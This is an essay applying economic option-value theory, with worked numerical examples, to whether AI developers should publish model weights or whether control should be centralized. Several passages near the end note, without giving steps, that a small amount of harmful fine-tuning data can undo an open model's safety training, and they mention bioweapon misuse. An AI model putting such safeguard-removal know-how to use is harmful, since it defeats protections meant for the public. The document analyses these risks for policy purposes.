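# Releasing AI model weights or centralizing control: how to weigh two choices that are hard to undo

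## The two decisions, and how economists value a choice that cannot be undone

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study or alter the model. The companies that build the most capable models therefore have to decide whether to publish the weights or keep them on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Governments face a related decision about who should control these models, and one option is to put them under a single authority. Releasing weights and centralizing control are both hard to undo. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for forests, dams and factories. Their methods carry over to AI fairly well, but they rest on assumptions that are much more likely to hold for a forest than for an AI model.

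### Publishing weights and centralizing control

*Open weights* are a trained model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The usual alternative is *hosted access*, in which customers use the model through the developer's servers and the developer can monitor, restrict or end that use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences. Open weights reach more people, who can customize the model more deeply and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take back access and by default does not see what users do.

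Meta found this out with LLaMA 1, a language model whose weights it offered in early 2023 to researchers who applied. By March, people were sharing copies over peer-to-peer networks. A developer can ask the platforms that host the files to remove them, which will stop some further downloads, but it can't reach the copies already on people's disks. It also can't rely on the refusals it trained into the model because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, users who have the weights can train them out. LLaMA 1 was weak by 2026 standards, but the same limits apply to a model that can break into company networks, where being unable to recall copies matters much more.

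*Centralized control* is a situation in which one government, or very few companies, decides who may use the most capable AI and for what. In an imagined case, a large country responds to a serious AI-assisted attack on its hospitals by putting all frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) under one national agency. Only the agency may train or run these models, and companies, universities and ministries must apply to it for access. Ten years later, a new parliament wants to return to the old arrangement. It can quickly repeal the statute, but by then the agency owns the large data centres, employs most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and can use the country's best AI in any dispute over its future. At some point in those ten years, the agency passed the point of *entrenchment*, after which nobody can make the holders of centralized control give it up without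 unacceptable harm or expense.

Withholding weights differs from centralizing control. If a dozen rival companies each sell hosted access, they have power over their customers, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for it. But a customer whom one company turns away can try another. Under centralized control there is no other company, or there are too few to make much difference. Whether withholding weights for a long time tends to centralize control is a separate, disputed question.

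*Irreversibility* is how hard a choice is to undo, and it ranges from easy to impossible. Textbooks usually treat it as absolute to keep the algebra short. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, treats clearing a forest as final, but then notes that a secondary forest may grow back and look much like the original, though with a different ecology. Once model weights are published, recalling the copies is close to impossible. The imagined agency is harder to place on this scale. It is physically possible to break it up, but how hard that would be depends on how much power it has gathered by the time somebody tries.

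### Wild land, a ring road and quasi-option value

The usual rule is to approve a project if its net present value, the expected benefits minus the expected costs, is above zero. Two papers in 1974 identified what goes wrong with this rule when nobody can undo the project. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined the development of natural environments, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

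The planner leaves out the prospect of learning. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*, the gain from being able to act on later information. It exists only if today's choice leaves the alternatives open. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value", which can be negative and, unlike quasi-option value, depends on attitudes to risk.

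Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument for a tract of wild land and two periods, present and future. The planner can develop the tract now (d = 1) or leave it alone (d = 0). Land that the planner leaves alone is still available for development in the second period, whereas developed land stays developed. Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period, which the planner knows, and B₂ for the benefit in the second, which depends on some unknown fact θ. Perhaps a plant on the tract will turn out to be valuable, perhaps not. A planner who expects to learn nothing about θ in the meantime values leaving the land alone at

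V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] },

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. This planner averages over the possibilities and then picks the use with the better average. A planner who will know θ by the second period can pick the better use in each possible case, and only then takes the average:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ].

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V\*(0). It is never negative, because choosing separately in each case does at least as well on average as choosing once for all cases (formally, this is Jensen's inequality). Developing now has the same value for both planners, because once the land is developed, neither can act on news about θ. The whole benefit of learning therefore comes from the option of leaving the land undeveloped.

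Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is a conditional form of the value of information, a more familiar idea in decision theory. It is the value of information to a planner who has kept both uses of the tract open. If a planner's best choice is to develop today whatever the prospects of research, the information has no value to that planner, but the tract's quasi-option value is still positive.

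Fisher and Hanemann put figures on this using a partly real example. In a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, a search found a wild perennial relative of corn, from which breeders might develop a cheaper crop. Ploughing the area beforehand would have destroyed that chance. They assume that preserving the habitat has a 25 percent chance of yielding any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that developing it has a 90 percent chance, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, yet the quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner who ignores learning would develop if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by any amount, but the correct rule requires a margin of more than $0.328 billion.

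The rule makes development harder to justify but doesn't forbid it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answer a critic by quoting Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against costs in the usual way. There is little empirical evidence on the size of this reduction. The OECD chapter reports two studies. In one, on tropical forest in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the increase was smaller than the one from properly counting ordinary benefits, such as those to other countries. The other was a small survey (158 people) on water quality in an Iowa lake. The compensation people wanted for committing at once, without another year to learn, was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result should be carried over to AI, but both are a reason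 to distrust claims that option value is always large or always negligible.

### The investor's version

Financial economists studied the same problem in investments such as factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) observes that most investments are largely irreversible and can be delayed, so a firm with an opportunity to invest is much like the holder of a call option. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on this idea in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). *Real option value* is the extra value of being free to choose when to commit, compared with having to decide now or never.

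Their simplest example is a firm that can spend $1,600 on a factory producing one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will go to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has a net present value of $600, so building passes a conventional appraisal. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen raises the net present value to $773. Waiting is worth more, despite the lost year of sales, because the firm avoids building a factory whose widgets would sell for only $100. The $173 difference is the real option value, the most the firm should pay for the freedom to wait.

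### A worked example for model weights

The same arithmetic applies to a decision about weights. The figures below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units of benefit to society. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting, so a unit of benefit counts the same in either period.

A developer has a capable model and can publish its weights now or hold them for one period. If it releases now, society gains 1 in the first period from research and new products. The second-period payoff depends on whether society's defences hold, for example whether software makers close the holes that attackers could find with the model and whether screening catches dangerous orders of biological material. With probability 0.6 the defences hold and the open model is worth +10. With probability 0.4 they fail and it is worth −12. If the developer holds the weights, society gets 0 in the first period,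 and the developer can still release them in the second, with the same possible payoffs of +10 or −12.

| Plan | Total if defences hold (0.6) | Total if defences fail (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +11 | −11 | 2.2 |
| Hold, then release whatever happens | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, learn which state is true, then decide | +10 | 0 | 6.0 |

If the developer must choose now or never, releasing is worth 2.2 and not releasing is worth 0, so release is the better choice. If it can wait but will learn nothing by waiting, its best plan after waiting is still to release, for an expected value of 6.0 − 4.8 = 1.2, which is less than the value of releasing at once. If instead it will know by the second period whether the defences hold, it can release only if they do, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

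Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for a developer that has held, which is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. It equals the damage of 12 that the developer can avoid because of the news, times the 0.4 probability that there is damage to avoid. Real option value is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best plan when it isn't, which is 6 − 2.2 = 3.8.

In this example, waiting is the better choice across a fairly wide range of odds. Let p be the probability that the defences hold. Releasing now is worth 22p − 11, and holding with full learning is worth 10p. Under the now-or-never appraisal, release is better whenever p is above one half, but a developer that can wait and learn should release at once only when p is above 11/12, or about 92 percent. Between those two figures, ignoring the option to wait leads to the wrong decision. At the original p of 0.6, releasing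 now would be better only if its first-period gain were above 4.8, rather than 1. That threshold is the quasi-option value, and the rule is the same as in the corn example.

### Why there are two numbers

For some years economists disagreed over whether quasi-option value and real option value were the same quantity. Fisher argued that the two models are formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof and split real option value into quasi-option value and *pure postponement value*, the effect of waiting when nothing is learned. In the example, holding without learning is worth 1.2 and releasing now is worth 2.2, so the pure postponement value is −1.0. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 4.8 gives a real option value of 3.8. The difference of 1.0 is the first-period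 benefit, which the world gives up by waiting and does not recover by learning more later.

The two values are sometimes equal. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the difference to what the decision-maker would do in the first period with no prospect of learning. Suppose the loss from failed defences is 20 instead of 12. Release now is then worth 1 + 6 − 8 = −1, so a developer with no prospect of learning would hold anyway. Quasi-option value and real option value are both 6, because the developer gives up nothing of value by waiting. The two values differ when release looks good on present knowledge, which is the case people argue about.

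Christian Traeger put the relation into general form in the working paper *What's the Option?* (2013) and then in the journal article *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). His easiest version to use adds a third term, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without any new information. One should postpone if the quasi-option value plus the simple option value exceeds the net present value of acting now. Here the two option values add up to 6.0 (4.8 + 1.2) and the net present value of acting now is 2.2, so the developer should wait, and the surplus is again 3.8.

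Keeping the numbers apart matters in practice because quasi-option value is positive in nearly every interesting case, including cases where waiting is a mistake. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with even odds, so its net present value is 1. If β is the discount factor, the present worth of one unit of benefit in the next period, then quasi-option value is β/2 and simple option value is β. Their sum exceeds the net present value only when β is above two thirds. When β is lower than that, the decision-maker should go ahead at once, even though quasi-option value is still positive. The argument "we would learn something by waiting, so we should wait" is therefore incomplete. One also has to show that the learning is worth more than what is lost by delaying, and real option value already accounts for that loss.

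Analysts also risk counting quasi-option value twice. The OECD chapter quotes the environmental economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who say that it measures the gain from a better decision procedure and is not a separate benefit to add to the others. In the example, the value of 6 for holding already includes the 4.8, so adding a bonus for "keeping options open" would count the same thing twice.

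The same reasoning applies to centralizing control. Setting up the imagined national agency now replaces developing the wild land as the irreversible act, and keeping control dispersed for now is the choice that preserves both possibilities. The formulas are the same. Applied on its own, the method recommends caution about centralizing control for the same reason it recommends caution about releasing weights.

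### Three assumptions

The figure of 6 for holding depends on three conditions, which the land-use literature mostly takes as given.

Quasi-option value depends on useful information arriving in time. If the developer will know no more in the second period than today, quasi-option value is zero and the example favours releasing now, at 2.2 against 1.2. The standard model also assumes that the information does not depend on the irreversible act, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. For example, botanists can research the medicinal properties of plants without anyone building on the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is any. If only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger. They thought independent learning was more common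 in environmental decisions, but treated this as an empirical question. It is not obvious which description fits AI models. A laboratory can test a model's ability to write attack code without publishing anything, but it may have to release the model to learn how well thousands of separate organisations would defend themselves against it. Tests also take money and effort, and in the example, research that costs society more than 3.8 would not be worth waiting for.

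The choice must also still be open when the information arrives. In land-use models this condition almost always holds, because the forest stays standing until the planner decides to clear it. The OECD chapter mentions climate policy as a harder case, where governments that delay controls to avoid wasting money let irreversible warming continue in the meantime. A developer that withholds its weights may likewise lose the choice while it waits, because someone else publishes a *substitute* (another model, obtained by any route, that gives people roughly the same capability) or because control over AI becomes entrenched.

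Finally, the person who chooses in the second period has to share the aims of the person who chooses in the first. Traeger's model has one decision-maker and one welfare function throughout, so it cannot represent a successor with different aims. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) relaxes this slightly. It derives option values for the case where future preferences are uncertain and finds that they give a strong motive for conservation, but its planner still maximizes everyone's welfare. The worked example needs a second-period decision-maker who publishes the weights when the defences hold, even if exclusive possession of the model has by then become very profitable or a source of political power. A developer that withholds the weights today in order to decide well later is relying on whoever runs the company or agency at that date.

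## What changes when both choices are hard to undo

Option value is an argument for caution about both publishing weights and centralizing control. The two arguments conflict only if avoiding one act means performing the other, or at least drifting towards it. If a middle course commits nobody to either, the arguments add up, and waiting is more valuable than when only one choice is hard to undo. The difficult case is a middle course that becomes harder to maintain the longer people follow it. The worked example, with a few more invented figures, shows both situations.

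### A middle course that stays open

Suppose society can publish the weights, centralize control, or do neither for now. Centralized control is worth +8 if the defences fail, because a single agency then keeps a dangerous model away from attackers. It is worth −9 if the defences hold, because society then has a monopoly on AI that it didn't need and can't easily undo. Centralizing has no payoff in the first period, and the probability that the defences hold is still 0.6.

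| Plan | Total if defences hold (0.6) | Total if defences fail (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +11 | −11 | 2.2 |
| Centralize now | −9 | +8 | −2.2 |
| Never do either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn which state is true, then choose | +10 | +8 | 9.2 |

With two actions, waiting was worth 6, and the developer did nothing if the defences failed. Now the developer can do something useful in that case, which adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and raises the value of waiting to 9.2. The best plan without learning is still to release later, worth 1.2, and the best immediate commitment is still to release now, worth 2.2. Quasi-option value therefore rises from 4.8 to 8.0, and real option value from 3.8 to 7.0.

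Being able to wait and learn can lead people who disagree about the odds to the same choice. Let p again be the probability that the defences hold. Releasing now is worth 22p − 11, centralizing now is worth 8 − 17p, and waiting with full learning is worth 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p. If society had to choose now or never, it should centralize when p is below 8/17 (about 47 percent), release when p is above 50 percent, and do neither in between. Someone who puts p at 0.3 would then centralize, and someone who puts it at 0.8 would release. Once waiting and learning are possible, both should wait. At p = 0.3, waiting is worth 8.6, against 2.9 for centralizing at once. At p = 0.8, it is worth 9.6, against 6.6 for releasing at once. Immediate release is better than waiting only when p is above 95 percent, compared with 92 percent in the two-action example. Immediate centralization is never better,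 partly because it brings no early benefit here. If it brought 1 in the first period, as release does, it would be better than waiting when p was below 1/19, or about 5 percent.

The table behind the figure of 9.2 assumes that releasing the weights rules out centralizing later, but a government could still take control of the next generation of models after this one was public. If doing so recovered the full 8 when the defences failed, releasing now would be worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × (−11 + 8) = 5.4. The advantage of waiting would then fall from 7.0 to 3.8, which is what it was before the example included centralizing, because the option to centralize adds 3.2 to both plans. A second irreversible choice strengthens the case for holding the weights only to the extent that publishing them would rule that choice out.

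### When control hardens during the wait

The three-action example favours waiting because it assumes that nothing can go wrong while society waits. To drop that assumption, we return to the simpler choice between releasing and holding, and suppose that control over AI becomes entrenched during the waiting period with probability h, the *lock-in probability*. If that happens, society loses 10 and the developer no longer has a decision to make. The loss is the same whether or not the defences hold, because it represents control that nobody chose based on evidence about the defences and that nobody can now end.

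With probability 1 − h the choice survives, and holding is worth 6 as before. With probability h it is worth −10. The expected value of holding is

(1 − h) × 6 + h × (−10) = 6 − 16h.

Each percentage point of lock-in probability lowers the value of holding by 0.16, of which 0.10 is the harm of entrenchment and 0.06 is the lost chance to act on what the developer has learned. Holding is worth 6 − 16h, where h is the probability that control becomes locked in during the wait. Releasing now is worth 2.2, so holding is better as long as h is below 3.8/16 = 0.2375. A lock-in probability of about one in four is enough to reverse the earlier result.

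That comparison is generous to release, because the figure of 2.2 makes no allowance for entrenchment at all. It treats publishing the weights as a complete protection against it. Let e be the *counterweight effect*, the share of the lock-in probability that release would remove. After a release, control still becomes entrenched with probability (1 − e)h, at the same loss of 10, so

value of releasing = 2.2 − 10(1 − e)h.

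Holding and releasing are equally good when 6 − 16h = 2.2 − 10(1 − e)h. Moving the terms in h to one side gives 3.8 = 16h − 10h + 10eh, and so

h = 3.8 / (6 + 10e).

| Share of lock-in probability that release removes (e) | Holding is better while h is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.63 |

The numerator is the real option value from the base example, the amount by which holding beats release when there is no danger of lock-in. The denominator is what a developer that waited loses if lock-in happens, which is an option worth 6 plus the part of the loss that an earlier release would have averted. In the last row, release does nothing to prevent entrenchment, but it is still the better choice if h is high enough. This is because the loss of 10 is equally likely either way, while a developer that waits may lose the option worth 6 before using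 it.

The size of the loss from entrenchment affects the break-even only if e is not zero. If the loss is L instead of 10, the break-even becomes 3.8/(6 + eL). When e is zero, even someone who thinks entrenchment would be a hundred times worse has no more reason to release than anyone else. With L at 100 and e at 0.5, the break-even falls to about 0.07. An argument for release based on how terrible centralized control would be is therefore incomplete without some reason to think that published weights would prevent it. A later section covers the evidence on that question. If an attack with an open model led a frightened government to take over the industry, e would be negative, and the break-even would be higher than 0.63.

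These probabilities apply to the whole waiting period. If the chance of lock-in is 10 percent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 0.2375 after about two years and seven months, and the break-even of 0.35 for e = 0.5 after about four years. At 2 percent a year, it takes more than thirteen years to reach 0.2375. A developer that says "wait until we know more" should therefore give its critics an estimate of how long that will take. A study of the defences may be as valuable after ten years as after six months if the choice is still open, but the choice is far more likely to be lost during the longer study.

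Waiting remains worthwhile under somewhat more erosion when it protects two useful choices, but only up to a limit. If the developer can wait, learn and then either release or support centralized control, and release would rule out centralized control, waiting is worth 9.2 − 19.2h. The break-even value of h is 7/(9.2 + 10e), which is 0.36 when release removes the whole lock-in risk (e = 1) and 0.49 when it removes half (e = 0.5).

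### How large a margin to ask for before committing

In the two-period example, all the news arrives on one date, but in practice it arrives gradually and is never complete. Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment covers this situation. Suppose committing has an unrecoverable cost I and brings benefits with a present value of V. As news arrives, V moves up and down at random in proportion to its size, with a volatility of σ a year. Let r be the interest rate and δ the payout rate, which is the benefits forgone by each year of delay as a share of V. The rule is to wait until V reaches a threshold V\* above I.

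To find the threshold, let F(V) be the value of being free to commit later. While it is right to wait, the return on this option has to equal its expected gain:

rF = ½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′.

A solution has the form F = AVᵇ, where b is the positive root of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

At the threshold, waiting and committing are equally good, so F(V\*) = V\* − I. The slopes of the two values must also match, because otherwise committing slightly earlier or later would be better, so F′(V\*) = 1. Together these conditions give V\* = I × b/(b − 1). If volatility is 0.2 and the interest and payout rates are both 0.04, the middle term disappears and the equation becomes 0.02b(b − 1) = 0.04. This gives b = 2, so the benefits must reach twice the cost before committing is the right choice.

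In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) applied the same rule with the same values to a pollution policy. In his example, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs society $2 billion, and an index of the damage per ton stands at $20. The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test once the index exceeds $16, so it already passes, but under the option rule it should wait until the index reaches $32. This multiple is very sensitive to uncertainty, and if volatility is 0.4, the threshold rises to about $60. When Pindyck allowed the policy to tighten gradually, the same multiple applied to each further cut in emissions. Breaking a commitment into steps therefore doesn't remove the margin, but it allows the cheapest steps to be taken first.

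Let λ be the yearly rate at which the chance to commit disappears, for instance because control has become entrenched. The required return on waiting then rises from r to r + λ, to compensate for the risk of losing the option. Pindyck mentions a related result from climate models, in which the risk of a sudden catastrophe that ends all further benefit acts like a higher discount rate. With λ at 0.10, the equation becomes 0.02b(b − 1) = 0.14, so b(b − 1) is 7, b is about 3.19, and the multiple is about 1.46.

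| Yearly rate at which the option disappears | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost (volatility 0.2) | Same, with volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 2% | 1.77 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 2.49 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 2.09 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 1.68 |

A 10 percent yearly chance of losing the option removes more than half of the extra margin at the lower volatility, but it doesn't restore the ordinary test, because the multiple stays above one however fast the option decays. Committing when the benefits are below the cost is justified only if lock-in does damage of its own and committing prevents that damage, which is the continuous version of a high e. Suppose that lock-in costs society half of I and that committing would remove the danger completely. Staying exposed then has an expected present cost of 0.10 × 0.5/0.14, or about 0.36 of I. Committing saves that amount, so the threshold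 falls to 1.46 × (1 − 0.36), or about 0.94 of the cost.

The formula applies to either act. For a developer considering publishing its weights, λ is the chance that centralized control becomes entrenched first. For a government considering centralizing, λ is the chance that somebody publishes an equally capable model, which would leave much less to control. Each side's fear that the other will act lowers its own threshold for acting, which gives the other side more reason to fear. Two irreversible choices can therefore produce a rush to commit, even if both sides would have preferred to wait and both have calculated correctly. A single planner deciding about one forest never has this problem, and the usual models leave it out.

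### Emissions and scrubbers

Economists have already studied two opposing choices in climate policy that are both hard to undo. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a country that emits too much can't quickly reverse the effect. But much of the cost of cutting emissions is just as permanent. If a utility fits scrubbers to a coal plant and later learns that the damage is mild, it can't resell them for anything near what it paid. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason both to emit less now and to spend less on cutting emissions now, and a country can't fully do both.

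Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, developed the theory of this tension between irreversible emissions and sunk equipment, and found that neither outweighs the other in general. As Pommeret and Prieur (2009) explain in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, the balance in his two-period model depends on quantities such as how fast the gas decays and how fast the equipment wears out. They also report a separate simulation by Kolstad in which the sunk equipment determined the result, so that uncertainty and irreversibility together justified weaker controls and higher emissions. The irreversibility of emissions mattered in that model only if society would at some point have wanted to remove more gas from the air than it emitted, which never happened for the values he chose.

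Pindyck likewise found that greater uncertainty about future damage is a reason to delay a costly policy. In his model, the more slowly the pollutant disperses, the lower the level of damage at which society should act. But Pommeret and Prieur point out that this permanence creates no option value of its own in the model, so the premium for waiting comes only from the policy's sunk cost. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, compared the effects of sunk abatement capital and long-lived gases in one two-period model. Sunk capital lowered the best first-period investment by more than long-lived gases raised it. They also let the risk of damage grow with the stock of gas, which raised the best investment at every level of permanence, but by less than sunk capital lowered it.

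By the early 2000s the literature therefore leaned towards the view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leads societies to adopt climate policy too early. Pommeret and Prieur later found that the answer depends on the cost of abatement. Their model rules out negative emissions and assumes that firms cannot reverse investment in abatement. If abatement is cheap, the option to adopt a policy later is valuable, and the optimal stock of pollution is higher than it would be without either irreversibility. If abatement is expensive, that option is worth less, and the permanence of pollution outweighs it. In their calibrated model the optimal stock was lower, contrary to the earlier view, so a society that ignored both irreversibilities would pollute too much.

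This work is a poor guide to which choice to favor for AI, because none of these economists measured anything about model weights and their disagreement comes largely from how they define the two irreversibilities. Two features of the dispute do carry over. The first is that an irreversibility matters only if someone might realistically want to reverse the act. Kolstad's simulation included no case in which anyone would want to reverse emissions. The worked example does include such a case for weights, because there is a 0.4 probability that the model does damage of 12 and its developer wants to recall it. Someone who thinks the next open model will be harmless in any case should give no weight to the permanence of its release.

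The other feature is that there is no neutral way to wait. A country that delays abatement goes on emitting, so it can slow one commitment only by speeding up the other. Whether holding AI weights works the same way is an open question. If a year of hosted access leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, the three-action example is the better guide. If each year gives a little more control to whoever runs the servers, holding weights is like continuing to emit, and it may be as hard as it has been for climate economists to tell whether the net effect is positive or negative.

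### Why the prospect of learning can favour the less flexible choice

Even when only one choice is hard to undo, the right response can be ambiguous. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the known conditions for the common claim that a country expecting better information about climate damage should emit less in the meantime. They had to derive a new condition. The earlier conditions come from Epstein (1980), who studied when the promise of better information makes people keep more options open in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*.

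Epstein's decision-maker chooses x₁ today, then receives a signal about an uncertain state of the world, then chooses x₂ from whatever options x₁ has left. Write π for the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the possible states zᵢ after the signal, and U for the resulting utility. The value of arriving at the second choice with beliefs π is

J(x₁, π) = max over the available x₂ of Σ πᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ).

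How better information affects the best x₁ depends on the slope of J with respect to x₁, which is the value of having chosen slightly more of x₁. If this slope is a convex function of π, a more informative signal raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is concave, such a signal lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x₁ and others lower it, even when the decision-maker's initial beliefs are fixed.

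The decision-maker does not know in advance which beliefs the signal will produce. A better signal spreads the possible beliefs further apart, towards certainty one way or the other, while their average stays the same. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output. So when the slope is convex in those beliefs, better information raises the average benefit of a little more x₁, and the best choice of x₁ is higher.

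Epstein's example of highways and farms meets the condition. A planner can pave part of a unit of farmland now and more of it later, but can never turn a road back into a field. Let x₁ be the farmland left intact. An extra acre of it has value in the second period only if the planner turns out to have too little farmland, since otherwise the planner will want to pave it anyway. The slope is therefore the larger of zero and a straight line in π. This is convex, so a planner who expects better information paves less now.

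In an all-or-nothing choice, only those who have not yet committed can use what they learn later, as with the wild land. Epstein therefore concludes that the prospect of learning more is never a reason to choose the irreversible act. This applies to the base example, where the choice is simply between releasing weights and holding them. It doesn't apply if a government can still centralize control of later models after a release, because those who have released can then still use what they learn.

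Expecting to learn more may not favor keeping options open when today's choice is a matter of degree and also changes what tomorrow's outcomes are worth. In Epstein's model of savings, a person divides wealth over three periods and will learn something about the return on investment before the second decision. Saving more today keeps more options open. The prospect of information increases saving if the person doesn't much mind uneven consumption across periods, but reduces it if the person strongly prefers a steady standard of living. Better information will make the later periods richer on average, and a person with that preference consumes some of the gain in advance.

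Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same two opposing effects in a model of pollution. A society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods. Better research will let society adjust its later consumption to the true danger, so it can expect to be better off and has a reason to consume more today. But research also makes the future harder to predict, because later exposure will depend on what scientists find, and this gives a prudent society a reason to consume less now. Prudence here measures how much people increase their savings when their future becomes riskier. In several standard cases, the prospect of research reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. For the most common type of utility function, that requires relative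 risk aversion to be below one, and published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100.

An irreversibility constraint, under which society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, is another reason for restraint but doesn't always determine the choice. In a numerical example with risk aversion of 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to below 2 with it. With risk aversion of 2, the effect of better information changed direction as the research improved, first lowering consumption slightly and then raising it.

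Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think their colleagues made too much of such cases. A condition like Epstein's is sufficient but not necessary, so the expected effect may still hold when the condition fails. They accept two real exceptions, a benefit function with an odd shape and a saver who insists on a steady standard of living, but consider both too special to matter much in practice. If benefits are simply added up over time with ordinary discounting, they say, the prospect of learning does favour flexibility. The worked example adds up benefits this way, so their conclusion applies to it. It may not apply to people who fear a catastrophe from AI. Many of them would give up a good deal of total benefit to avoid a single terrible period, which makes their preferences closer to the saver's than to the standard case.

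Narain and colleagues also offer a more useful definition of flexibility, which they developed using Epstein's model of a firm. The firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information leads it to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. Epstein considered this result ambiguous. Narain and colleagues reply that the number of machines that gives the firm the most flexibility, measured by the range of output it can still reach, also differs between the two cases. They therefore ask whether the prospect of learning moves a choice closer to the point of greatest flexibility.

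When both choices are hard to undo, neither more openness nor more control is always the cautious choice. Policies range from publishing every model at once, through various kinds of restricted access, to a single agency that controls everything, and both extremes are hard to reverse. If the most flexible policy lies somewhere between them, people who expect to learn more should move towards it from either side. A government that has already centralized a good deal may therefore have to loosen its control to keep its options open.

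## The case for holding back weights while the risks are studied

A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes the weights of its GLM models. People who want to hold back the most capable models start from the same asymmetry. They argue that if a needless delay means losing some months of benefits and a mistaken release does harm that nobody can undo, it is better to study the model first.

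### What a developer gives up by publishing

Publishing the weights also weakens the developer's other means of control. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Most people lack the computing power to run and retrain the largest open models, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

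Once the weights are released, the developer also can't see what users do with the model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. If those scientists had been running an open model on their own machines, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing or closed their accounts. The claim comes from Anthropic itself, and it can't show how many others the company missed.

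No one can switch off an open model in an emergency, either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models can't have such a switch and that the bill in effect exempts them.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that nearly all the defences AI companies describe depend on keeping the weights away from attackers. Its author calls open source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and doesn't support regulating open models today. He or she asks people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is still time, but concedes that no such alternatives may exist.

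### Models that could help build weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the argument to a narrow class of models. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put a model that can do the work of an expert virologist in the second group, and compare its weights to a bioweapon "cookbook" that anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public.

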